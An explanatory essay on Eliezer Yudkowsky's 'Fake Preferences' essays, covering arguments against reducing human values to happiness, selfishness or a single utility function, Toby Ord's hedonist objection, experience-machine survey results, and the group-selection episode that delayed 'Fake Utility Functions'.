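# Fake Preferences: Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays against reducing human values to one goal

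## What are the Fake Preferences essays, and how did they come to be written?

"Fake Preferences" is a group of seven short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence. He posted them on a blog in 2007 and 2008, and they are now part of his book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015). In them he mainly argues against the idea that everything people value comes down to one thing, such as happiness, self-interest or the survival of their genes. Yudkowsky thinks that people who hold a theory like this don't actually use it to make their choices. He also thinks that a powerful AI built to pursue one such principle would miss most of what people care about.

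The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Rationality* and describes Yudkowsky as a decision theorist and one of its researchers. In 2006 he began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The blog often discussed AI, and in late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of posts about how quickly an AI could improve itself. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, a community site that now hosts the old posts and their comments. Readers call his linked essays of 2006 to 2009 "the Sequences". In his preface to *Rationality* he describes them as "two years of daily blog posts" and says that in hindsight he did many things wrong.

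### Utility functions, two kinds of value, and Friendly AI

A utility function gives every possible outcome a score. An agent with such a function prefers outcomes with higher scores, and when it can't be sure what an action will lead to, it weights each possible score by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a traveller scores arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 4. The train is on time with probability 0.7, so taking it has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The coach is on time with probability 0.5, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and the traveller takes the train.

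Under this definition, the scores can depend on anything. The traveller might add points for a window seat, subtract some for the fare, and subtract a great many if the train hits somebody. Or the function might have a single term, such as the number of minutes the traveller spends feeling happy. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), the fourth of the seven essays, Yudkowsky complains about people who assume that the right function is short. He points out that a utility function "can contain an arbitrary number of terms". He uses "fake utility function" to mean a single principle that someone offers as the source of all value, though their actual choices come from many other values.

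Real people fit the picture only roughly. In *Ends*, his introduction to the essays on value, the book's editor, Rob Bensinger, writes that humans care about consequences, "but not consistently enough to formally qualify as agents with utility functions". For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has no utility function, because tea would have to score higher than itself. A person's "utility function" is therefore best taken loosely, as shorthand for what they care about and how much.

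A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something they want because it leads to something else. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the example of taking ibuprofen for a headache that comes on while he is writing a blog post. The pill has only instrumental value, because he would have no use for it if the headache went away by itself. But he wants to be free of pain both for its own sake and because it lets him finish the post. Since one thing can have both kinds of value, the fact that an action makes someone happier doesn't show that happiness was their only reason for doing it.

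"Friendly AI", with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's early term for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. In an earlier technical report, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he tried to describe the design features that would make such an AI benevolent. A program could be charming in conversation and still not be Friendly if pursuing its goals would ruin people's lives.

### One post and its thirty-one prerequisites

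Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought they had found the one simple goal to program into a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) so that everything would turn out fine. He planned a single post in reply. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he explains, half apologizing and half joking, why it came out more than a month late.

The reply was due at the turn of October and November 2007, right after a post called *Fake Justification*. Yudkowsky wanted an example of people getting a simple goal's implications wrong, and the strongest one he knew came from biology, where some researchers had expected natural selection to make animals act for the good of their group. He first meant to mention it in passing, then decided it needed its own post. A few hours into writing that post, he noticed that he was still explaining how evolution works and hadn't reached group selection.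 He moved the explanation into a separate post, *An Alien God*, which also grew too long, so he moved some of its material into further posts.

This went on for five weeks. Each time he sat down to write *Fake Utility Functions* he thought of something else that readers would need to know first. Yudkowsky published 34 posts between 2 November and 4 December, and he names 31 of them as preparation for this one. They fall into rough batches:

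- *An Alien God*, *The Wonder of Evolution* and *Evolutions Are Stupid* supplied the basic biology for *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. Yudkowsky also hoped that some familiarity with evolution, which designs things without having a mind, would help readers stop picturing every designer as a human one.
- *Evolutionary Psychology* and two related posts prepared the ground for *Thou Art Godshatter*, his explanation of why a simple utility function wouldn't be enough for creatures like us. Humans, he writes, are "a thousand shards of desire".
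- *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, *Leaky Generalizations* and *Lost Purposes* dealt with means and ends, and with how easily people hold on to a local goal after losing sight of what it was for.
- *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* was about a genie and the request "Get my mother out of that burning building!", which sounds complete and leaves out nearly everything the speaker wants. *Artificial Addition* and *Truly Part of You* took up the more general mistake of recording a process's answers without acquiring the process.
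- *Fake Selfishness*, *Fake Morality* (2007) and *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* were about principles that people profess and don't live by. *Evolving to Extinction* and one other post did similar work against genetic fitness as the supreme goal.
- *The Affect Heuristic*, *The Halo Effect* and half a dozen more explained the "happy death spiral", in which admiration for an idea feeds on itself until the idea seems to explain or justify everything. Yudkowsky thinks this is one of the main things that goes wrong when people find their single great principle.

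Yudkowsky was ready to write the essay on 6 December, but he first posted *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, saying that the story of the delay was already long enough for one post. The real essay followed about ten hours later. He had warned readers not to expect a grand climax, and the essay is short, with a listed reading time of four minutes on LessWrong. The next day he was writing about how beliefs harden inside groups, and by 12 December he had published *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007).

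Readers had mixed reactions to the month's essays. One commenter was grateful for what amounted to an annotated bibliography. Another wondered whether the blog had been better when it was just about overcoming bias, and suggested that Yudkowsky start his own blog. A third asked where the essays were going. Yudkowsky answered that he had no grand conclusion planned. He wanted people to understand what the Friendly AI problem was and why it was hard, since in his experience the main difficulty in discussing it was getting anyone to understand the question.

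### The seven essays

Only four of the seven essays in "Fake Preferences" come from that month. Yudkowsky had moved on to other topics by the summer of 2008, when he wrote the other three: *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, *Detached Lever Fallacy* and *Dreams of AI Design*. These are about the mistakes people make when they imagine artificial minds. The date for *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* comes from MinibearRex, a LessWrong user who later reposted the Sequences one by one to be discussed again. The short summaries in *Rationality Reading Group* (2016), from a group that worked through the whole book, are a good guide to each essay's claims.

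| No. in the book | Essay | First posted | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 257 | *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* | 22 November 2007 | People value some things apart from any happiness those things bring. |
| 258 | *Fake Selfishness* | 8 November 2007 | People who preach selfishness mostly do what they wanted to do anyway, and find a selfish reason for it. |
| 259 | *Fake Morality* | 8 November 2007 | The reasons people give for being moral are often not what makes them moral. |
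| 260 | *Fake Utility Functions* | 6 December 2007 | No simple goal will reproduce the choices that human values lead to. |
| 261 | *Detached Lever Fallacy* | 31 July 2008 | Familiar words about minds hide a great deal of machinery, which a machine won't have unless someone builds it. |
| 262 | *Dreams of AI Design* | 26 August 2008 | Having a mind makes people feel that they know how to build one, and they don't. |
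| 263 | *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* | 25 June 2008 | "AI" covers an enormous range of possible minds, so asking what AIs will be like is a trick question. |

The book does not present the essays in the order Yudkowsky wrote them. The essay on happiness comes first, though he posted it two weeks after the two that follow it, and the last essay is the oldest of the 2008 group. He wrote the first three to prepare for the fourth, *Fake Utility Functions*. The 2008 essays have no similar link to it, so the seven are not a single argument that he planned from the start.

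### What the editor did

Bensinger put *Rationality* together for MIRI, which released it in March 2015. It holds 333 of the blog essays in 26 parts, lettered A to Z. In his release post, he explains that readers had long complained about the lack of a default order. He says the old Sequences looked "more like a complicated, looping web than like a line", and he wanted something readable from front to back. He calls four of the parts almost completely new, meaning that the posts were old but nobody had grouped them before.

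"Fake Preferences" is almost certainly one of those four. In September 2013, MIRI published its plan for the ebook and asked for suggestions in *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook* (2013). The plan has no part with that name. It mentions *Fake Morality* only in a list of posts outside the Sequences that essays in the Sequences link to, and counts three such links. One commenter, who had just read most of Yudkowsky's posts in three days, recommended including most of the listed posts and leaving out *Fake Fake Utility Functions*. The finished book does both, so it includes the essay that took a month of preparation but not the post that explains why.

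Bensinger changed the text of the essays much less than their order, judging by *Fake Utility Functions*. The book version follows the blog post almost word for word. He corrected "All Over Goals" to "All Other Goals" and tidied some punctuation, but missed another error ("humans can said to be have values"). He may have changed other essays more, since one reader of the release post complained that the book felt "neutered" and cited an example from a different essay that had become blander.

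He made two real cuts in *Fake Utility Functions*. One is a parenthesis near the start, in which Yudkowsky says the essay ought to come as an anticlimax to anyone who has read all his posts since 31 October. The other is an addendum at the end, in which Yudkowsky says that Overcoming Bias wasn't yet ready for a discussion of Friendly AI as such, and that this post was only about why simple utility functions fail to compress human values. Both cuts are understandable, since the passages make little sense outside the blog. But the addendum limited what the essay was meant to establish, and without it a reader of the book could easily mistake a four-minute essay for Yudkowsky's whole case about dangerous AI.

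The book keeps most of the month of preparatory posts but spreads them across several parts. According to its table of contents, it includes 27 of the 31 prerequisites: ten in Part L, on evolution; eight in Part J, on death spirals; five in Part M, on goals and purposes; one in an early part on bad explanations; and three alongside *Fake Utility Functions* in "Fake Preferences". The other parts all come before "Fake Preferences", so someone who reads straight through still meets most of the background first, though they may have forgotten some of it by page 1329, where "Fake Preferences" begins.

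### Where the essays sit in the book

The 26 parts make up six books, and "Fake Preferences" is Part U, the first of three parts in the fifth book, *Mere Goodness*. Bensinger says Part U is about failed attempts at theories of value. He uses "theory of value" to mean an account of what people care about, which includes food, friendship and a trip to the cinema as well as moral duties.

Part V, "Value Theory", is about what stands in the way of a better theory and what such a theory should look like. It has 17 essays, according to the list in Bensinger's *Mere Goodness* (2015). Some are about how moral beliefs can be justified, and others are about what would make a future worth living in. The best known is probably *Value is Fragile*. Parts U and V are more closely connected than their titles suggest, because Yudkowsky posted *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, now the third essay of Part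 V, the day after *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, now the last essay of Part U.

Part W, "Quantified Humanism", is about using a theory of value to make decisions. Its 11 essays deal with cases where calculation and moral feeling conflict, such as whether good ends justify bad means, and with preferences between gambles that don't fit any consistent utility function. Much of it is about when people should trust a snap judgment and when they should overrule it. Bensinger thinks this is the most important of the three topics, and says no single answer covers every case.

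## Do people really aim only at happiness or self-interest?

The first essay in "Fake Preferences" begins with a prediction by the futurist Greg Stock, who said in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible, but that he wouldn't voluntarily take them. Stock replied that research couldn't compete because the pills would be so much more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. He was surprised that Stock found this attitude surprising.

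In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky uses the pill to argue against the view that all human desires reduce to a desire for happiness, whether one's own or other people's. He accepts that thinking only about happiness sometimes gives the right answer. For example, lawmakers who banned oral sex would have done better to ask what people enjoy. But such cases can't show that happiness is the only thing worth caring about.

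As with the ibuprofen, an act can make someone happier without happiness being their only reason for it. Yudkowsky thinks that if it were the only reason, it would be hard to explain how anyone could care about other people for their own sake, and not just as a source of warm feelings. Anyone who wants to reduce all value to happiness has to show that it is the only consequence that counts in every decision, not just that it plays a part in most decisions or is the most important consequence in every one. Yudkowsky says he got this point from a paper by Sober and Wilson.

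In ordinary life it is hard to check whether scientists want only the joy of discovery, because those who discover something usually enjoy it too. The pill separates the two by offering more joy and no discovery. Someone who wanted only the joy would take it, so Yudkowsky's refusal suggests that he wants the discovery as well.

Yudkowsky thinks full value needs both a real achievement and a person to enjoy it. A screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one ever sees them would be worth nothing to him. For the same reason, it would disturb him if people retreated into simulated worlds and fell in love with characters who had no inner life, even if they never found out. He also cares whether people reach a good outcome through their own efforts or a more powerful being arranges it for them.

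In Yudkowsky's view, experience seems to be necessary for value in a way that achievement is not. He thinks pictures without a viewer are worth nothing, but he values freedom from a headache, which isn't an achievement. Hedonists have used this asymmetry in their arguments.

Some of his readers replied that if he turns down the pill, turning it down must make him happier. One commenter had argued this way with a classmate who went to a job he disliked in order to support his son. The commenter thought the classmate was happier with the job and a fed son than he would be with no job and a starving one. Another reader compared two cases. In one, a close friend of yours dies. In the other, your friend lives, but a change to your brain makes it seem to you that they have died. You feel just as bad either way, but if you value your friend's life, the outcome in which your friend lives is better.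 The first commenter eventually agreed that what makes a person happy is different from what makes the world better by that person's standards. If "happiness" means whatever a person chooses, the theory can't be wrong, but only because it no longer makes much of a claim.

One reader also noticed that the exchange with Stock resembled a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. *Robert Nozick's Experience Machine* (Wheatley, 2020) quotes one of his reasons, which was that the machine allows no actual contact with any deeper reality. Yudkowsky's reasons have more to do with achievement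 and freedom, but both cases keep the pleasure and take away what it was supposed to be about.

### Testing what people say about their motives

In *Fake Selfishness*, Yudkowsky tested the claim of a man who said that he was purely selfish and that Yudkowsky should be too. Yudkowsky asked why a selfish person wouldn't want everyone else to be altruistic, so that he could exploit them. The man replied that a selfish Yudkowsky would see that it was in his interest to play a productive role in the economy, and wouldn't support laws that infringed on other people's property. But Yudkowsky was already a libertarian of sorts and didn't support those laws. He had also taken a job that he expected to benefit many people, including this man, over one that paid more. So the man had little to gain by converting him, and could surely have used his time more profitably.

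Yudkowsky then asked whether the man had set out to be selfish and concluded that preaching selfishness was the most selfish thing he could do, or had wanted to convert people and looked for a selfish reason afterwards. The man admitted it might be the second.

Yudkowsky suggests some other questions for people who call themselves selfish:

- Would you die now to save the Earth, if the alternative was to live comfortably for one more year and then die along with everybody else?
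- Would you rather stub your toe, or have a stranger tortured for fifty years without your ever knowing about it?
- Would you steal a thousand dollars from Bill Gates if nobody could ever find out? (This one is for selfish libertarians only.)

These are good questions because they remove the usual selfish explanations for decent behaviour, such as reputation, guilt and fear of getting caught. Someone who would still stub their toe has at least one unselfish preference. But a person could answer every question selfishly and mean it. The test identifies people who wrongly describe themselves as purely selfish, but it doesn't show how many there are.

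In *Fake Morality*, Yudkowsky discusses religious fundamentalists who ask what would stop people from murdering each other if they didn't fear hell. He imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, credibly threatens to kill you if you enter a bathroom between seven and ten in the morning. If Omega withdrew the threat, you would be relieved, not horrified that nothing would keep you out of the bathroom. So a believer who is horrified by the idea that God might stop punishing murder must already have something against murder apart from the punishment. Yudkowsky adds that fundamentalists don't ask what would stop people from eating pork, though they should find that question just as alarming if fear of God were their only guide.

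One commenter found a flaw in this argument. People who cared only about their own safety would also be horrified to hear that God had stopped punishing murderers, because a neighbour who no longer feared punishment might murder them, whereas a neighbour who uses the bathroom at eight in the morning does them no harm. The believer's horror shows an independent aversion to murder only if they fear what they themselves might do. Many believers probably do have that fear, but the horror alone doesn't prove it.

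Religious readers mostly objected that they didn't hold the view. One pointed out that most Protestants officially believe people are saved by faith, whatever their conduct. Another, a philosopher who signed as Selfreferencing, said that most religious philosophers don't think right and wrong depend on God's commands, and that reward and punishment aren't their main reason for obeying God. Yudkowsky answered that this was why he had specified fundamentalists, and that it couldn't be a caricature when sincere believers did use the argument. Selfreferencing replied that he considered himself a fundamentalist too. I think these objections limit how many believers the essay applies to but don't weaken its argument, which requires only that some people talk this way.

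Selfreferencing also said he expected that if he lost his faith, he would still think murder was wrong but would probably stop believing in traditional sexual morality or in respect for the sacred. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that believers wouldn't lose all sense of moral direction. But it means that some of a believer's values may depend on the belief, and a believer has reason to worry about losing those.

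### Which way a justification runs

Near the end of *Fake Morality*, Yudkowsky describes two philosophers. The first recommends selfishness because people who try to improve society end up interfering with their neighbours and making everyone unhappy, while the best-paid jobs are the ones that benefit society most. The second recommends altruism because people don't like jerks, and those who contribute to society are happier. Judged by their reasons alone, the first philosopher cares about society and the second cares about himself.

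Yudkowsky turns this into a general test in *Fake Utility Functions*. Suppose somebody says that only complexity is worth valuing, and defends this by saying that in a world full of complexity, mothers would love their daughters. That person evidently values a mother's love already and is using it to make complexity look good. If complexity were really the source of all value, they would have to argue instead that a mother's love matters only because it is complex, and would matter less if it became simpler. In Yudkowsky's sillier example, you'll sell more bananas by saying that they lead to better sex than by saying that sex is good only when it leads to bananas.

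However, people choose arguments to suit their listeners. A vegetarian who cares about animals may tell a friend who doesn't that beans are cheap, and we shouldn't conclude that the vegetarian's real concern is money. The direction of an argument shows what the speaker expects the listener to value, and only sometimes what the speaker values. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that the real altruist of his two philosophers is whichever one actually holds doors open for little old ladies.

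### Wanting and liking

The evidence so far comes from what people say in arguments and imaginary cases. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, another LessWrong writer, added neuroscience in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*. He first asks people whether they would let scientists connect them to a machine that gives maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life, and then launch them into deep space where nobody could interfere. Most say no. But people can be mistaken about their own desires, so he also cites evidence that the brain has separate but overlapping pathways for wanting something and liking it.

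Researchers can measure liking without asking anyone. Rats and human infants both lick their lips when they taste sugar water and gape when they taste something bitter, and these reactions change with hunger much as human reports of pleasure do. Wanting depends heavily on the brain chemical dopamine, while liking doesn't. Patients with Parkinson's disease have lost many of their dopamine neurons, but chocolate milk tastes as good to them as ever. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no more sign of enjoying it. Drugs that raise dopamine in people make them want more of the drug without making them like it correspondingly more.

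Very salty water normally disgusts rats, but they like it when their bodies are short of salt. In the most telling experiment, researchers gave it to rats that had never been short of salt until then, and found brain signals of wanting the very first time. The rats couldn't have been remembering an earlier pleasure, because they had never enjoyed salt that strong.

These findings make it hard to believe that desire simply tracks pleasure. They don't quite show that people knowingly aim at other things, since someone could crave a drug because they wrongly expect to enjoy it. The salt experiment avoids that problem, but only for rats. Writers also disagree somewhat about how to interpret the two systems. Scott Alexander, in *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* (2011), suggests that liking is how positive reinforcement feels from the inside, though he admits that this isn't the view in formal research.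 Tooming (2022), in *What does pleasure want?*, uses the distinction between wanting and liking to argue that a pleasant experience needn't make us want to continue it, contrary to what many philosophers and psychologists assume.

One reader asked Muehlhauser who was arguing that an AI should maximize pleasure because pleasure is all that people want, and whether this was supposed to be the best case for a morality based on happiness. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had made a more developed version of that complaint to Yudkowsky four years earlier.

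### Toby Ord's objection

Ord's objection depends on a standard philosophical distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* separates psychological hedonism, which claims that only pleasure and pain motivate us, from ethical hedonism, which claims that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. The two claims are independent, but they are easy to confuse, partly because Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, asserted both in the first two sentences of his best-known book. Ord told Yudkowsky that he thought psychological hedonism was false and ethical hedonism was probably true. He also thought it was good that people don't aim at happiness, because helping your lover out of love makes you happier than helping them in order to be happy.

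This means that Yudkowsky could fight to avoid Stock's pill and still have a better life if someone slipped it into his drink. His refusal is a fact about his psychology and doesn't settle what is good for him. Ord returned to the point in December 2007, in the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*, with the example of a person whose brain malfunction makes them sincerely try to lose their happiness, friends, education and knowledge. That person values having a life that is in fact worse for them.

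Yudkowsky answered that he had already made his case in the happiness essay. Ord said the essay was only about what people aim at. Yudkowsky then asked why he should listen to someone who says happiness is all that is good for him, when he regards refusing the pill as an important moral decision. "Why would I not simply reply 'No'?" Ord thought neither side was ahead, since each was reporting an intuition.

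Yudkowsky's next reply was more careful. He experiences morality as objective, in the sense that moral questions have answers that can surprise him, but he thinks a differently built mind could experience a different morality. A valid argument for hedonism would surprise him less than a valid argument for torturing children, but it would still surprise him very much, and anyone who recommends hedonism now needs to have that argument now. He also asked what Ord would accept as an argument against it. Ord found this hard to answer, since he thought that if utilitarianism was true it was true by virtue of its concepts, rather like 3 + 3 = 6. His best attempt was that a good argument would show hedonism about a person's good to conflict with something that many people find clearly false, and still find clearly false after a lot of reflection. (One comment in the thread appeared under Ord's name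 by mistake, and he disowned it.)

Ord did have positive arguments, which he had sketched under the earlier essay:

- Most of the things we seem to want for their own sake turn out, when we ask ourselves honestly, to be things we wouldn't want if they didn't make us happy. People who disagree about particular cases are probably failing to imagine them without the happiness.
- Our lives can't go better or worse because of things that never affect our minds, such as what somebody else does behind closed doors.
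- Theories on which a good life is one that satisfies your preferences count too many preferences. Ord and his wife each prefer the other's life to go well, so would married people count twice as much as single ones? By the time we have thrown out the preferences that shouldn't count, he thought, we are back at hedonism.

The first of these passes Yudkowsky's own test. Ord says that friendship and art are good because they lead to happiness, rather than recommending happiness because it leads to friendship and art. Yudkowsky said the believer in a single principle would need this kind of argument, so Ord's hedonism, whatever its faults, isn't fake in the sense of the essays.

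I think Ord is right on the narrow point. Yudkowsky asked whether we *should* care about things apart from the happiness they bring, and he answered mainly by describing what he does care about. The research on wanting and liking gives Ord some support. An addict can want a drug intensely while hardly liking it, and few people would conclude that the drug is good for the addict. But Ord's second argument is also an intuition, and someone who minds being deceived behind closed doors won't share it. Yudkowsky was also talking about where he wants to steer the future, not only about whose life goes well. He could grant that the pill would make his own life better and still not want a future full of people taking it. To rule that out, Ord must also claim that the most ethical outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness, and he gave no separate argument for that.

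Other hedonists have made the same complaint independently. In a blog post replying to Yudkowsky, Cooijmans (2014) writes that he doesn't see why our conception of terminal values should explain our behaviour. *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a post with a score of minus one, appeared on LessWrong in February 2025.

### What people say about the experience machine

Ord used what many people find clearly false on reflection as his standard, and philosophers have since collected some evidence about such judgments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that most people's refusal to plug into an experience machine wouldn't prove that reality is valuable. The refusal supports that conclusion only if the value of reality best explains it.

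Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, proposed a different explanation. Perhaps people just prefer to keep the life they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. He told undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine that their whole life so far had taken place inside an experience machine, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. The The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for his three versions of the story:

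| What students heard about their real life | Chose to unplug |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multi-millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared a great deal about reality, many more of them should have left the machine for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that the usual refusal to plug in isn't good evidence that people value contact with reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) still defends this reading and adds risk aversion as another possible cause of the refusal. The encyclopedia article gives only the 13 percent figure, which makes the reversal look much bigger than it was. It also criticizes the study for its small sample and for giving too little detail about its methods.

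Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that status quo bias can't fully explain the students' choices either. The machine was the status quo in all three versions, but far more students left it for Monaco than for prison. Rowland thinks the natural explanation is that people value both pleasure and reality, and often give more weight to pleasure.

Dan Weijers, a philosopher who surveyed marketing and philosophy students, tried to remove the bias altogether. Of the 79 students he asked Nozick's original question, only 16 percent would plug in, but about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the rules of the story, such as a worry that the machine might break down. He then gave 82 students a story about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Asked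 what was the best thing for Boris to do *for himself*, 54.5 percent chose the machine. The wording matters because the question is about Boris's good, which is what Ord cared about, rather than what the students would do.

Rowland objects that Boris would enjoy life much more in the machine, so somebody could value reality and still send him there. He changed the story so that both lives were equally happy and put it to 81 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Seventy-three said that Boris should choose the real life. The encyclopedia article dismisses this survey because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, because Rowland had asked everyone to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, while most said that reality mattered in itself.

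A better objection is that nobody has to give anything up to choose the real life in Rowland's story. Even someone who is 95 percent sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, just in case. So his result shows that few people are certain of hedonism, but not how much they think reality is worth. Measuring that takes cases where choosing reality means giving something up, and people's answers in those cases are split much more evenly.

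One such case resembles Stock's pill. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less drastic offers, including an experience pill. According to the encyclopedia article, 29 percent accepted the machine and 53 percent the pill, perhaps because the pill changes how you feel without cutting you off from the world. Stock's pill would also leave you in the real world, with a joy you hadn't earned. Yudkowsky's refusal is enough to show that he wants something besides happiness, but judging by these figures, about half of the people he might have asked could have sided with Stock.

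## Why would no simple utility function capture human values?

Someone who refuses Stock's pill wants at least one thing besides happiness. They might want only two or three others, though, and a programmer could write a list that short into an AI in an afternoon. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky argues that this wouldn't work either. He doesn't set out his reasoning in order, but it comes to this:

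1. A utility function can have any number of terms, so nothing in the idea of a utility function favours a short one.
2. Evolution left humans with many separate values. People didn't derive these values from one another, or from some deeper value.
3. A superintelligence that had every human value except one could still produce a terrible outcome.
4. Only a person's whole morality reliably reproduces the choices that person would make. Any substitute will go wrong in cases its designer didn't foresee, and will need endless patches.
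5. So nobody should expect a simple utility function to stand in for human values.

The point about utility functions is true by definition. The claims about evolution and missing values need support.

Yudkowsky says that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a thesis LessWrong readers call "complexity of value". The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One short line of code can print a million zeros, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the results.

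### Where so many values came from

Natural selection favours genes only because they leave more copies of themselves, yet it produced humans, who invented condoms. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why we don't simply want to spread our genes. A creature with that one goal would eat because it knew that starving animals have no offspring, and it would give up sweets as soon as they reduced its chances of reproducing. He thinks such a creature is possible in principle.

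For millions of years, no animal could have understood the goal. An animal can't foresee that sugar eaten in the fall will become fat, which will keep it alive through the winter so that it can mate in spring. But if sugar tastes good, the animal only has to learn how to get more apples off the tree. Genes for such rewards spread because the rewards usually led to more offspring. Over time animals acquired separate rewards for eating, building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and much else.

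When our ancestors became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. This was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around genetic fitness, a concept biologists have understood properly only in the last century or so. People still enjoy sugar and sex when neither helps them pass on their genes.

This is a good explanation of why a single process could produce creatures with many goals, but it doesn't establish how many. Yudkowsky's "thousand" is a figure of speech. His evidence that the values are separate comes from ordinary life. A mother can love her daughter without doing any moral philosophy or working out what else her love might lead to.

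Even if a short list of values covered nearly everything that matters, Yudkowsky says that leaving out one value could be disastrous. He mentions Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots built to serve people and guard them from harm take over all the work and forbid anything risky. In Yudkowsky's reading, the robots are designed to give people everything they want for themselves except control over their own lives. A story can't show that this would happen, and he claims only that it could. An AI that ignored our fondness for cinnamon would do little damage, but its builders would need a fairly good idea of the full list to know which omissions are harmless.

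### Supergoals and the complexity machine

Yudkowsky thinks he may have encouraged the search for a single goal himself. In his early writing, he called the outcome that an agent steers towards its "supergoal". By "super" he meant a parent goal from which all the agent's smaller goals would descend. Some readers took it to mean the greatest goal ever, from which they could derive the whole of ethics, and fell into happy death spirals. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, he writes that such people "keep finding nicer and nicer things to say about it".

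He adds that people offer solutions fastest when a problem is very hard. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had noticed this in groups he led, and told them to discuss the problem thoroughly before anyone proposed an answer. All this may explain why believers in a simple goal are so confident, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since people can also become attached to a correct answer.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that maximizes complexity. Its supporter says it would encourage mothers to love their children because the relationship between them is so complex. The supporter has started from the conclusion and then found a justification for it, and has also stopped searching too early. An AI that maximized complexity would go on to check whether anything else was more complex.

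Suppose the AI has 1,000 bits of memory to fill, and measures complexity in Kolmogorov's sense. It could store a record of family life, but family life has patterns. The child wakes up, wants breakfast and can't find a shoe, and the next day it all happens again. A program of, say, 400 bits could use these patterns to reproduce the record. Random noise has no such patterns. There are 2^1,000 ways to fill the memory and fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one filling in 1,024 can have a complexity below 990. Almost any random string is therefore far more complex than the family record, so the AI fills its memory with noise.

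The supporter could answer that this is the wrong measure. In *Measuring Complexity* (1994), Nick Szabo points out that describing a hot gas takes a great many bits, as does describing a condor's DNA. He prefers "logical depth", the amount of computation needed to produce a pattern, which is low for the gas. This measure rules out noise, but the AI will now look for whatever has the most logical depth. The output of a very long, pointless calculation would qualify, and it also contains no mothers.

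People have seriously made proposals of this kind. In 2012 a LessWrong user suggested in *complexity based moral values* that humans already base their morality on a vague notion of complexity. A reader replied that complexity is a result of the things we value, not the reason we value them.

Other single goals fail under the same search. Freedom often makes people happier, but Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a site for explaining difficult ideas, points out that an AI devoted to happiness would look for better methods than protecting freedom, and would do best with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

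### The biologists who expected restraint

A mistake some biologists made about breeding led Yudkowsky to write a month of preparatory posts. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes how Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and others believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. *The False Allure of Group Selection* (Tooby, 2023) similarly says Wynne-Edwards thought that individuals sacrificed their reproduction to keep the local group within what its environment could support.

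Selection among individuals works against this, because foxes that breed freely leave more cubs than foxes that hold back. The biologists relied instead on selection among groups: restrained groups would be less likely to starve, and would send out colonists to replace groups that had died out. This can happen, but a restrained fox leaves uneaten rabbits for everybody, including the cubs of unrestrained foxes. A gene for restraint spreads only if

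C/B < F_ST

where C is the cost to the restrained animal, B is the benefit to others, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours who benefit. If holding back costs a fox one cub and saves four of its neighbours' cubs, C/B is 0.25, and the neighbours must on average be more closely related than half-siblings.

Yudkowsky cites a simulation of groups of 25 animals in which altruistic restraint lowers an animal's fitness by 3 percent, but purely altruistic groups do twice as well as purely selfish ones. Both types of animal survive. If the groups have 50 members, or if restraint lowers fitness by 6 percent, the selfish type takes over completely.

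In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created strong group selection in the laboratory. He kept flour beetles in separate groups and repeatedly bred from the groups with the fewest adults, and in another set from the groups with the most. After nine rounds, the groups selected for small size averaged 20 beetles and those selected for large size averaged 178, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Yudkowsky reports that the small groups stayed small because the adults had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

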